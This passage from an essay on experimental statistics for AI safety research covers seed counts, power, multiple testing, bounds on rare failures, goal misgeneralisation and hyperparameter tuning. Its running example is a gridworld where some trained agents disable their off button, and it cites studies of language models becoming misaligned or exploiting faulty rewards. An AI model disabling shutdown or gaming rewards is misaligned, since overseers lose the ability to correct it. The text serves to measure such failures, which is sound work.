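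The 2018 paper also contains a likely false negative. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore differently. With five seeds each, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, but Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that the test would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% with ten. They then ran ten seeds per version and found a significant difference. Their calculation was for a one-sided test, which detects a difference in one direction only. The two-sided formula above would have required 12 seeds, or 13 with the correction.

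A pilot study of five runs is an unreliable basis for this calculation. Colas and colleagues give an example in which the correct spread leads to 17 seeds per method, but a pilot that happens to underestimate the spread by 40% leads to only 7. With 7 seeds, the study would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting the difference it was designed to find. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more seeds in the main study than the formula gives.

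### Combining results from several tasks

Researchers often compare methods on many tasks and want a single overall score. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend using a stratified bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for that score. It resamples the runs separately within each task, so every resample has the same number of runs per task as the original data, and recalculates the overall score for each resample. Combining tasks gives the bootstrap more data than a single task would, but Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals are still too narrow with only three runs per task.

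For the overall score, they favour the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores, pooled across all runs and tasks. One extreme run can shift an ordinary mean a lot but barely affects this one. The interquartile mean also needs fewer runs than the median to reach the same precision, because it averages half of the scores, whereas the median depends on only the middle one or two.

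That resistance to extreme results can be a serious drawback in safety research. If a researcher trains 20 agents in the off-button gridworld, and 4 always disable the button while the other 16 never do, the mean failure rate is 20%. The interquartile mean is 0%, because it discards the five highest and five lowest failure rates, including those of all four bad agents. Reporting only the interquartile mean would hide the most important finding, which is that a fifth of the agents always disable the button.

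A performance profile avoids this problem by showing the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. In the example, it would show that a fifth of the runs have a failure rate above 50%, and that the same fifth are above 90%. Patterson and colleagues note that a confidence interval shows how precisely a study has measured the average, but not how much individual agents vary. To show that variation, they suggest a tolerance interval, a range intended to contain a stated share of the agents.

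The same resampling can show how reliable a ranking is. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes drawing 200,000 resamples and counting how often each algorithm ranks first, second and so on. If an algorithm ranks first in the published table but in only half of the resamples, the data aren't enough to tell which algorithm is best.

### What 20 seeds showed in safe reinforcement learning

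To measure how much extra seeds help, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight learning methods with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of the eight simulated robot safety tasks in CRAX. They calculated the half-width of the 95% confidence interval (the distance from the mean to either end) as a percentage of the mean. Across the tasks, this averaged about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

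Adding more seeds narrowed the intervals only slowly, so Tomilin and colleagues used ten for their main results. At ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on two navigation tasks but around 30% on three harder tasks, in which agents had to push a block, walk with some of their legs raised, or step around hazards. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because in an occasional run the agent learned nothing useful.

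Each additional seed adds less precision, but that doesn't mean ten seeds are enough. The number needed depends on how large the difference between the methods is. If each method's average score is known to within 30%, the difference between them is uncertain by about 42% of the average (30% × √2), so ten seeds can separate them only if one is far better. On the two easier tasks, the difference is uncertain by only about 7% of the average.

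On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, but the next 17 did not match them. A researcher who stopped at three would have had a seemingly precise result and no way to tell from the interval that it was misleading. This is a good reason to choose the number of seeds before seeing how closely the first few agree.

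### Stopping early, picking runs and testing many things

The false-positive rate is 5% only if the researcher chose the sample size and the comparison in advance. Suppose a researcher trains five agents with each of two methods and runs a test. If the result isn't significant, the researcher trains five more with each and tests again, up to a maximum of 25 per method. If the methods are identical, this procedure, which statisticians call optional stopping, has about a 14% chance of producing a significant result at some point, because each additional test can produce a false positive.

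Researchers can look at the results early without inflating the false-positive rate if they plan the looks and make each test stricter. With five equally spaced looks, a p-value threshold of about 0.016 at each look keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. *AdaStop* (2023) presents an adaptive test for comparing deep reinforcement-learning agents that addresses the practical reason for optional stopping, which is to avoid unnecessary runs.

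Picking runs after seeing their scores can make identical methods look different. Colas and colleagues note that some papers report the average of only the best-performing runs. Suppose a researcher trains 20 agents with each of two identical penalties, then reports the average of all 20 for the first penalty and of the best five for the second. If failure rates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the second penalty will look about 12 points better. That gap is larger than the 10-point difference the study might have set out to detect. Reporting the best five for both penalties would treat them equally but understate both failure rates.

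Researchers sometimes have a good reason to exclude a run, such as a simulator crash. Krishnamachari recommends writing the exclusion rule before the experiment, never basing it on the score, and reporting how many runs it removed. If a safety mechanism makes training crash in one run out of ten, that crash rate is one of the experiment's results.

False positives also become more likely as a researcher runs more tests. In 20 independent tests of methods that don't differ, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests the threshold becomes 0.0025, and the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference in the off-button gridworld rises from 16 to about 30 per method. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of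 false positives among the reported findings.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, shows that a large effect can remain significant after a severe correction for multiple tests. For one model, the study compared two kinds of training input on 32 paired seeds. Inputs formatted like the task changed the model's score by an average of 12.6 points in either direction, compared with 1.1 points for the other kind, and the change was larger in all 32 pairs. The p-value was about 5 in 10 billion, and the difference was still significant after correction for all 290 tests in the analysis. The paper also reports the nonsignificant comparisons. It doesn't claim that task-like inputs make improvements more frequent, since scores fell as well as rose.

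A correction for multiple comparisons accounts only for the tests that a researcher reports. A researcher who looks at the failure rate, the average reward, the final checkpoint and the best checkpoint, and then writes up whichever shows a difference, has had four chances to find one but reports a single test. Krishnamachari advises choosing one primary measure before the experiment and reporting the secondary ones whether or not they are favourable. For the off-button gridworld, the primary measure would be the failure rate in the final evaluation, and the goal-reaching rate would be secondary.

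### When many seeds cost too much

The obvious objection to all this is the amount of computation it takes. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Position* that rigorous benchmarking will often require a prohibitive amount. They think this is one reason poor practice has persisted despite many calls for improvement. They propose using another kind of experiment alongside benchmarking, rather than lowering the standard.

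Their argument is strongest for studies that rank many algorithms on many tasks, because each seed has to be run for every algorithm on every task. A study of one safety mechanism can address a much narrower question, such as whether agents in this gridworld disable the button less often with the penalty than without it. With the illustrative spread of 10 points, 34 runs would be enough to detect a 10-point difference. At the speed of Reveron-Fonseca's laptop experiment, those runs would take less than four hours.

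Fast simulators also make larger studies practical. Tomilin and colleagues ran their full evaluation, with hundreds of training runs, in two weeks on one GPU. They estimate that the equivalent work would take nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used set of tasks of this kind. On one task, a run of 500 million steps with a standard learning method took 13 minutes, so 20 seeds would take less than four and a half hours. However, the underlying physics engine doesn't yet support every type of collision that the slower version can simulate.

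The objection is much more serious for language models. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) applied the same formula to his own training runs, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. He calculated that detecting a 5-point gain would take 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. These numbers won't fit every project, since they rest on one person's experiments. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses a similar standard deviation, 4.4 points, and calculates about 11 seeds per method for a 6.3-point difference and 40 for a 3.2-point difference, with a stricter target of 90% power.

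A few seeds can be enough when the difference is large compared with the spread. *PolicyLong* (2026) compared two ways of training a language model to handle long texts, using three seeds for each. The average gain was 1.67 points, and neither method's scores had a standard deviation above 0.16 points. A paired *t* test gave a p-value of about 0.004 and a 95% interval of 1.19 to 2.14 points. With only three pairs, a difference must exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and this one was 15.1. The concern from CRAX still applies, because three runs may agree by chance.

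Researchers who can't run more seeds may be able to reduce the spread between seeds instead. In one of Verma's comparisons, storing the model's weights in a compressed 4-bit format cut the standard deviation between seeds to about a third. The number of seeds needed depends on the square of the spread, so it fell from 56 to about 7. Verma had also claimed, from a single seed, that the compressed model performed as well as the uncompressed one, but he withdrew that claim when he applied the seed calculation to his own earlier results.

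## How many runs does it take to show that a failure is rare?

Comparing averages can hide a rare bad run, which is what matters most about a safety mechanism. A developer usually deploys one trained agent, so good runs by other agents don't make up for a bad one. If 19 agents in the off-button gridworld leave the button alone and one always disables it, the average failure rate is only 5%, but a developer who deploys that agent has no working off button.

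A safety claim is often that a failure is rare, and the evidence is often a few runs in which the failure never happened. A short calculation shows how little so few runs can establish.

### What a clean set of runs rules out

Let *p* be the probability that a training run produces an unsafe agent. In the off-button gridworld, a researcher might call an agent unsafe if it disables the button in more than 1% of its 1,000 evaluation episodes. One run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

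(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If *p* were any higher, more than 95% of studies of this size would have had at least one unsafe agent. With 30 or more runs, the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and warned that zero events in a series doesn't mean the event will never occur.

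| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the share of unsafe agents | 3/*n* | Chance of a clean set if 1 run in 10 is unsafe | Chance of a clean set if 1 run in 100 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 4% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | under 0.1% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | under 0.1% | 5% |

Five runs with no unsafe agent are compatible with a method that produces one almost half the time. If one seed in ten produces an unsafe agent, five seeds will produce none 59% of the time, and a researcher needs 29 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

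Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a hundred fails takes 299 runs without a failure. At the speed of Reveron-Fonseca's laptop experiment, that is about 32 hours of computing. If one of 300 runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%, and bringing it back below 1% takes a total of 473 runs with no further failures.

These limits are one-sided, which suits a claim that a rate is low. Statistical software often gives a two-sided 95% interval instead, and for 30 clean runs its upper end is 11.6% rather than 9.5%. Either is acceptable if the researcher states which one they used.

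The calculation also requires the researcher to fix the method before starting the runs it uses. Suppose a researcher tries ten penalty sizes with five seeds each and reports the one that produced no unsafe agents. Even if every size produced unsafe agents half the time, there would be a 27% chance that at least one size produced none in its five runs. The researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the penalty first and then training new agents on seeds not used to choose it.

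*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several zero-failure limits compounds their pessimism. If a researcher watches for ten kinds of failure in 30 runs, sees none, and adds up the ten limits of 9.5%, the total is a useless 95%. Treating "any of the ten" as a single outcome gives a limit of 9.5%, because none of the 30 runs showed any of them.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution for *p* before the experiment, and updates it with the results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a prior should include what people already know, partly because priors meant to be neutral can give different results. After 30 runs without a failure, for example, a prior that treats all values of *p* as equally likely gives a 95% upper limit of 9.2%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice,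 gives 6.2%. There may be little prior knowledge about a new toy environment. Whatever analysis a paper uses, it should therefore report the number of runs and failures so that readers can apply their own prior.

### Unsafe agents and unsafe episodes

Two versions of the penalty can have the same average failure rate of 5% but fail in different ways. With the first, one agent in 20 might disable the button in every episode while the other 19 never do. With the second, every agent might disable it in 5% of episodes.

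In the first case, a developer can train several agents, test them and discard the bad one. A few episodes are enough to recognise a bad agent, but it takes 59 training runs to have a 95% chance of producing one. In the second case, 59 episodes with a single agent give the same chance of seeing a failure, but discarding agents doesn't help because the next one will be just as bad. A developer can tell the two cases apart by how much the failure rate varies between seeds. Its standard deviation would be about 22 percentage points in the first case and, with 1,000 episodes per agent, about 0.7 points in the second.

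Failures can be rare both across agents and across episodes. Suppose one agent in ten is faulty, and a faulty agent disables the button in one episode out of 100. With 30 seeds and 100 episodes each, the researcher has about an 86% chance of seeing a failure. With 1,000 episodes each, the chance is 96%, and further episodes hardly help because the remaining risk is that none of the 30 agents is faulty. A researcher who reports clean runs should therefore also say how many episodes each agent played. The same formula applies within a run, so an agent with no failures in 1,000 episodes could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

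A safety score averaged over episodes can hide a few very bad ones. Tomilin and colleagues apply their cost limit of 25 to a policy's average over 128 episodes, so a policy with a cost of 5 in 120 episodes and 300 in the other 8 would average about 23 and pass. This is a reasonable test of their constraint on expected cost, but it doesn't show that the robot rarely has a very bad episode.

Discarding bad agents also works only if the test predicts how the remaining ones will behave later. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined this for image classifiers trained with different seeds, comparing their certified robustness on two test sets. Certified robustness means a mathematical proof guarantees that slight changes to an image won't change the classifier's answer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one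 set also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966. On Mars Frost, another image collection, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so many seeds that did well on the first set were ordinary on the second.

### Agents that look alike until conditions change

Suppose the off button always sits in the same cell during training. One agent may learn to avoid the button and another to avoid that cell. Both have a failure rate of 0% while the button stays there, but the second agent may press the button if someone moves it.

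D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. They compared models using stress tests, evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In every area, models that did equally well on ordinary tests gave different results on the stress tests, and changing the random seed alone could cause this.

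D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the task, such as when a skin-cancer classifier learns to rely on the ink doctors draw around suspicious marks. Any good learner would learn that shortcut, so it would appear with every seed and one run might be enough to find it. Under underspecification, models trained with different seeds behave differently, so one run shows only one of the possible outcomes.

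Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the best-known examples of goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning, where an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Agents trained with different seeds made the same mistake, even though the reward had never distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". Underspecified training doesn't always lead to different behaviour across seeds, since the learning method may favour one solution.

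In another of their tests, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it usually chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this maze in a simpler form, which cut a training run from 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their training seed and tested each on the same 1,000 levels.

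Most of the 100 agents also preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went to the line, while others still went to the gem. Most were still good at reaching an object. The agents probably split because they see an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either channel, depending on the seed. In a version with plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the red line and the yellow gem, which suggests that the channel accounts for much of that preference but not all of it.

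Ramanauskas and Şimşek next trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. At that rate, a study with 30 seeds would have about a 6% chance of including such an agent. But one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, and a search that wide tends to find some agent that is unique in some way. Agent-439 is therefore good evidence that rare outliers exist, but it only weakly indicates how common any particular kind is.

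Recent work on language models also finds that results vary across seeds. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. They tested 12 open-source models with multiple seeds and over a million responses. Only 2 models showed the effect consistently across seeds, while the other 10 showed it in some seeds or in none. A study with one seed per model could not have told these cases apart.

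*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested sets of training documents meant to stop misbehaviour learned in one setting from spreading to others. With one set, every seed stayed close to the lowest possible rate of misbehaviour. With each of the other sets, and with a rival prompt-based method, the misbehaviour spread in at least one seed. The main curves average over seeds, and the paper warns that this hides wide variation in when the misbehaviour began. The appendix plots each seed separately.

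### How to report the worst runs

Plotting one point per seed takes little space and shows whether a high average comes from one terrible agent or many mediocre ones. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of how to read a language model's internal workings, is a good example from outside safety research. It trained eight models that differed only in their starting weights and data order, and its main table lists all eight, including the three that failed to train properly. The study set those three aside based on the quality of their predictions, a criterion it fixed before calculating the measure of interest.

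A count of unsafe agents should come with an exact confidence interval, calculated from the binomial distribution. Suppose a researcher trains 30 agents in the off-button gridworld. Three have failure rates of 98%, 40% and 1%, and the other 27 have a rate of 0%. By the definition above, 2 of the 30 are unsafe, or 7%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.8% to 22%. The common normal approximation would give −2% to 16%, which includes impossible values and understates the upper end.

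The researcher should also report the worst agent's failure rate, here 98%, and the number of runs, because more runs give more chances to find a bad agent. If one in ten agents is unsafe, the worst of 5 will be unsafe 41% of the time and the worst of 50 almost always. Comparing the worst of 5 runs of one method with the worst of 50 of another would unfairly make the second method look less safe. After 30 runs, a researcher can use the zero-failure formula to conclude with 95% confidence that at most 9.5% of future runs would do worse than the worst one so far.

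A tail average, the mean of the worst runs (for example, the worst tenth), depends less on a single agent. In finance it is called conditional value at risk. For the 30 agents above, the worst three have a mean failure rate of 46%, compared with 4.6% for all 30. With 10 runs, however, the worst tenth is one agent, so the tail average is the same as that agent's failure rate.

The interquartile mean is 0% for these 30 agents. It leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the runs, so a failure that affects fewer than a quarter of the agents doesn't change it. A safety study can still use it to measure typical performance, such as how often agents reach the goal.

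The interval also has to match the claim. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used four or five reinforcement-learning runs per condition to test whether training a model on artificial documents stops it from becoming more broadly misaligned when it learns to exploit faulty rewards. The error bars in its main figure pool the evaluation samples from all the runs. This describes those models well but, because of the design effect, can make the training method look more predictable than it is. An appendix shows each run individually and gives intervals across runs, which belong in the main figure when the claim is about the training method.

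### Searching for rare failures

If failures occur only in unusual situations, a researcher can look for those situations instead of waiting for them to turn up. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses this idea in training. In one of its gridworlds, a mouse has to find cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of levels and scores run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. When α is smaller than the shortfall that training tolerates, this mouse counts as good enough. Likewise, averaging test scores over ordinary levels will barely reveal the fault.

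When training levels were sampled at random, agents in this gridworld kept going to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with methods in which an adversary selects levels where the agent scores far below the best possible score (high-regret levels). All of these methods produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of levels had it outside the corner.

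The search had two weaknesses that matter equally in testing. First, an adversary that could only reuse levels it had already drawn helped little when revealing levels were extremely rare. Second, the adversary needed a reliable measure of regret. In a harder gridworld with keys and chests, one version estimated the best possible score from the best score seen so far. Agents seldom did well on the revealing levels by chance, so the estimate was poor there and the most flexible adversary did worse than random sampling.

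A researcher who finds a failure still has to estimate how often it would occur, by weighting the failure rate in each situation by how often that situation normally arises. Suppose a version of the off-button gridworld draws new walls for each episode, and one layout in 1,000 puts the button right next to the start. This layout has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 ordinary episodes. A researcher could instead run 500 episodes with the rare layout and 500 with ordinary ones. If the agent disables the button in 100 of the rare-layout episodes and none of the ordinary ones, the rare layout contributes 20% × 1/1,000, or 0.02%, to the estimated overall failure rate.

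Reporting 0.02% as the overall failure rate would be a mistake. The 500 ordinary episodes without a failure show only that the rate in ordinary episodes is below about 0.6%, a limit 30 times as high. The 0.02% figure is right only if the researcher has identified every situation in which the agent fails and knows how often each one occurs. Importance sampling, the general form of this method, weights each episode by its normal probability divided by its probability in the test, so it cannot correct for situations that the test never produces.

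These methods reduce the number of episodes needed, but not the number of training runs. A researcher can choose a difficult layout but can't tell from a seed number whether it will produce an unsafe agent. If unsafe agents develop through a recognisable early stage, a technique called splitting may help. The researcher saves the state of each run that reaches that stage, then continues it several times with new random numbers. If one run in ten reaches the stage, and one in ten continuations ends in an unsafe agent, the overall rate is about one in 100. Continuations of the same run share its early history, so the researcher still needs many separate starting runs. Splitting also misses any agent that becomes unsafe by another route.

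## Which parameters should be varied, and how?

Running more seeds shows how a method behaves only at the settings tested. Patterson and colleagues give the example of a learning rule that becomes unstable in a small test world. A researcher adds momentum, which carries part of each adjustment into the next, at its usual strength of 0.9, and the rule fails with every seed. More seeds at 0.9 would give no evidence about how the rule behaves at 0.1 or 0.99.

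The same gap exists for a safety mechanism. Anyone who adopts the penalty from the off-button gridworld will train a different agent in a different environment, so they need to know how far the settings can change before the penalty stops working.

### Three groups of settings

A toy experiment has settings for the learning method, the environment and the safety mechanism. In the off-button gridworld, the learning method's settings are the learning rate, the amount of exploration and the number of training steps. The environment's settings are how often the supervisor presses the button and how far the agent must walk to disable it. The safety mechanism has one setting, the penalty *w*.

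Varying the learning method shows whether a result depends on one way of training. Varying the mechanism shows how strong it has to be and what it costs in performance. Varying the environment can change the problem itself, and in this gridworld a researcher can calculate by how much. Let *q* be the probability that the supervisor presses the button and *L* the number of extra steps needed to disable it. Leaving the button alone earns 40(1 − *q*) − 4*q* points on average, and disabling it earns 40 − *L* − *w*. Disabling therefore pays when

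*w* < 44*q* − *L*

In the original version, *q* is 0.5 and *L* is 4, so the threshold is 18 points and a penalty of 20 is enough. If the supervisor presses the button in 60% of episodes instead of 50%, the threshold rises to 22.4 and the same penalty is too small. Testing only the original version would not have revealed this, however many seeds were used.

Tomilin and colleagues varied all three groups in CRAX. They searched over the hyperparameters of each learning method, built every task at three levels of difficulty, and tested stricter and looser limits on cost. In one task, for example, each level requires a spider-like robot to keep one more leg off the ground. No method was best across all the tasks, so a study with only one task could have produced a ranking that did not hold on another.

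### How unequal tuning creates false gains

Researchers also vary settings to find good ones, which is called tuning, and this can make a useless mechanism look effective. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a new mechanism, none of which has any effect. The researcher runs each version with five seeds and reports the one with the lowest average failure rate, but runs the baseline, the method it is compared with, with five seeds at its default settings only.

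With the illustrative spread of 10 percentage points between seeds, an average of five runs has a standard error of 4.5 points. If these averages are normally distributed, the lowest of 20 will typically be 1.87 standard errors below the true failure rate, so the mechanism will appear to reduce failures by about 8 points. With 100 versions, the apparent reduction will be about 11 points.

Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias. If Ḡₕ is the average score measured at setting *h*, then

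E[maxₕ Ḡₕ] ≥ maxₕ E[Ḡₕ]

The best measured score tends to exceed the best setting's true score. For failure rates, where lower is better, the lowest measured rate tends to be too low. Trying five baseline settings would shrink the false gain in the example from 8 points to about 3, and trying 20 would remove it on average.

Tuning can also bring real improvements, which makes an untuned baseline unfair for a different reason. Patterson and colleagues compared "Deep Q", which looked like a new agent but was ordinary deep Q-learning, with a freely available version of the same algorithm on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. The available version did much worse with its default settings, which someone had tuned for another environment, but improved greatly once they retuned it for Lunar Lander. The original gap was therefore evidence about tuning rather than about a new idea.

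Patterson and colleagues advise extra effort on the baseline, because researchers know their own method best and have usually spent months adjusting it. They also point out that one working setting is enough to show that a new method can solve a problem, but showing that the old method consistently fails requires a wide search of its settings, since a different learning rate might have made it work.

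In safety research, a badly tuned baseline can mislead in either direction. An agent that learns poorly may look safe because it never discovers the off button. Or it may reach the goal so seldom that the mechanism does not seem to reduce performance by comparison.

Patterson and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, testing the same number of settings for every method, though they acknowledge that no procedure guarantees perfect fairness. If a study tests 12 combinations of four penalties and three learning rates, it should also test 12 settings for the baseline without a penalty, perhaps by combining four amounts of exploration with three learning rates.

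### Keeping tuning seeds apart from reporting seeds

A setting can score best in tuning because it suits the particular seeds used to choose it. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) tuned standard learning methods with several automatic search programs, then tested the best settings on new seeds. One task was Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum and lower scores are better. With a single tuning seed, one program found settings that scored 71 on that seed but 341 on new seeds. The settings found by random search scored 78 on the tuning seed and 137 on new seeds.

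Using more tuning seeds helped up to three, at which point random search scored 88 in tuning and 99 on new seeds. With more than three, results on new seeds generally got worse. A few tuning seeds can therefore help a researcher choose settings, but a separate test is still needed.

The standard remedy is to tune on one set of seeds and test on another. A researcher might tune the penalty on seeds 1 to 5, fix every setting, and then train new agents on seeds 101 to 130 for the published result. In the example with 20 useless versions, the apparent gain of 8 points would, on average, disappear in the test. Both methods need both steps, because comparing one method's tuning score with the other's test score is unfair too.

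Patterson and colleagues note a limitation of this procedure. The second stage measures the chosen setting accurately, but that setting may be a poor choice, so a narrow interval can create false confidence about the best the method can do. They suggest resampling the first-stage runs many times and choosing a winner each time, which shows how much the choice and its score vary. However, each resample scores the winner on the same runs used to select it, so the average remains optimistic, and a claim about the chosen setting still needs new seeds.

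The score used for tuning also matters. If a researcher picks the learning rate with the lowest failure rate, information from the hidden reward enters training, even though the agent never sees that reward directly. Tuning on the observed reward and keeping the hidden reward for the final test gives more realistic results.

Eimer and colleagues set out a procedure for every method in a comparison, including the baselines. Before tuning, the researcher separates the training and test sets, including their seeds, and then chooses the settings to search, their ranges, the search method, the search budget and the score to optimize. The researcher then tunes on the training seeds, tests on the test seeds, and reports all of these choices.

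Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning as many hyperparameters as possible with automatic tools, while Patterson and colleagues prefer to use sweeps to understand a method and advise against reporting performance at the best settings found for each environment. For a safety mechanism, the latter approach seems the better default, since a developer needs to know how the mechanism behaves at the settings they will use. But tuning is necessary for a fair baseline, and it need not take many runs. On three video-game tasks, one of the automatic tools used 64 runs or fewer to match or beat published settings that had taken 810 runs to find by hand.

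### Sweep designs and what they cost

The simplest parameter sweep starts from a base combination and changes one setting at a time. A full grid tries every combination of values, so its size grows exponentially with the number of settings. Eimer and colleagues point out that seven settings with three values each require 3⁷, or 2,187, runs.

Latin hypercube sampling spreads parameter combinations more evenly across the chosen ranges than random sampling does. To draw 100 combinations, it divides each parameter's range into 100 equal slices and uses each slice once. Other methods fill the space evenly with a fixed sequence of points. *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (2015) compares these methods with Latin hypercubes.

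Sampling has an advantage over a grid when only a few settings matter. In Eimer and colleagues' experiments, one or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation in each environment, but these differed between environments. If only the learning rate matters, the 2,187-run grid tests just three learning rates, whereas 100 sampled combinations test 100.

Morris screening is a way to find out which settings matter with relatively few runs. It starts from a random combination and changes each setting once, in random order, which takes *k* + 1 combinations for *k* settings. It then repeats this from several other starting points. A setting is important if changing it changes the result by a large amount on average, ignoring the sign. If the size of the change varies a lot between starting points, the setting's effect depends on the other settings or is nonlinear. Statisticians are still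 refining designs of this type, as in *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026).

Sobol analysis also estimates how much of the variation comes from each setting, but it requires many more runs, as the table shows for seven settings. The table's times assume one run per combination at the speed of Reveron-Fonseca's laptop experiment, about 6.5 minutes per agent.

| Design | Combinations for *k* settings | Seven settings | Time |
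|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, three values each | 1 + 2*k* | 15 | 1.6 hours |
| Morris screening, *r* = 10 starting points | *r*(*k* + 1) | 80 | 9 hours |
| Random or Latin hypercube | Any number *N* | 100 | 11 hours |
| Full grid, three values each | 3ᵏ | 2,187 | 10 days |
| Sobol analysis, *N* = 500 | *N*(*k* + 2) | 4,500 | 20 days |

A researcher with a slow experiment can screen the settings first and study only the important ones in detail. They can also fit a statistical model to a few hundred finished runs and calculate the Sobol indices from its predictions. This calculation takes almost no time, but errors in the model's predictions make the indices less accurate.

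### When two settings matter only together

Suppose the off-button gridworld has no penalty and the researcher varies two settings, long exploration and frequent button presses, each of which is off or on. Without long exploration, the agent never finds the dead end. Without frequent presses, the supervisor presses the button in only 5% of episodes, so leaving the button alone earns 37.8 points on average and disabling it earns 36. The agent disables the button only when both settings are on, because it must both discover the route and gain from taking it.

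Suppose an agent fails only when two settings are both on. A researcher who starts with both off and changes one at a time will test three combinations and see no failure. Neither setting will appear to matter, and the researcher would conclude that the agent is safe, although a quarter of the possible combinations are unsafe. If the researcher had started with both settings on, both would have appeared to matter, because turning off either one removes the failure. Ten randomly chosen combinations would include at least one unsafe combination 94% of the time, regardless of how many irrelevant settings the researcher also varied.

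Sobol indices express this dependence in numbers. Let *Y* be the outcome, here 1 if the agent disables the button and 0 if it doesn't, and let each setting be on half the time. The first-order index of setting *i* is the share of the variance in *Y* that the setting explains alone:

*Sᵢ* = Var(E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*]) / Var(*Y*)

The total index adds every effect that the setting has in combination with others. It is the share of variance that remains, on average, when all the other settings are fixed:

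*Tᵢ* = E[Var(*Y* | all settings except *Xᵢ*)] / Var(*Y*)

In the example, *Y* is 1 in one of the four combinations, so its variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The average of *Y* is 0 with long exploration off and 1/2 with it on. The variance of these two averages is 1/16, so the first-order index of long exploration is 1/16 ÷ 3/16 = 1/3.

The total index for exploration uses the variance that remains when press frequency is fixed. This variance is 0 when presses are rare, because exploration then makes no difference, and 1/4 when they are frequent, because exploration then determines the outcome. The average is 1/8, and dividing it by the overall variance of 3/16 gives a total index of 2/3. The same calculation gives 2/3 for press frequency. Each setting alone explains a third of the variance, and the remaining third comes from their interaction. A total index well above the first-order index is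 therefore a sign that changing one setting at a time may mislead.

To estimate the indices, a program draws two separate samples of *N* combinations. For each setting, it makes a copy of the first sample and replaces that setting's values with those from the second. This adds *kN* combinations to the first 2*N*, for a total of *N*(*k* + 2). Each copy differs from the first sample only in the replaced setting, so comparing the outcomes of the copy and the first sample gives that setting's total index. The copy shares only that setting with the second sample, so comparing the outcomes of those two gives the first-order index.

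The indices depend on the ranges and distributions the researcher chose. If each setting in the example were on only a tenth of the time, the first-order indices would fall to 0.09 and the total indices would rise to 0.91. A paper that reports Sobol indices should therefore report the range and distribution of every setting.

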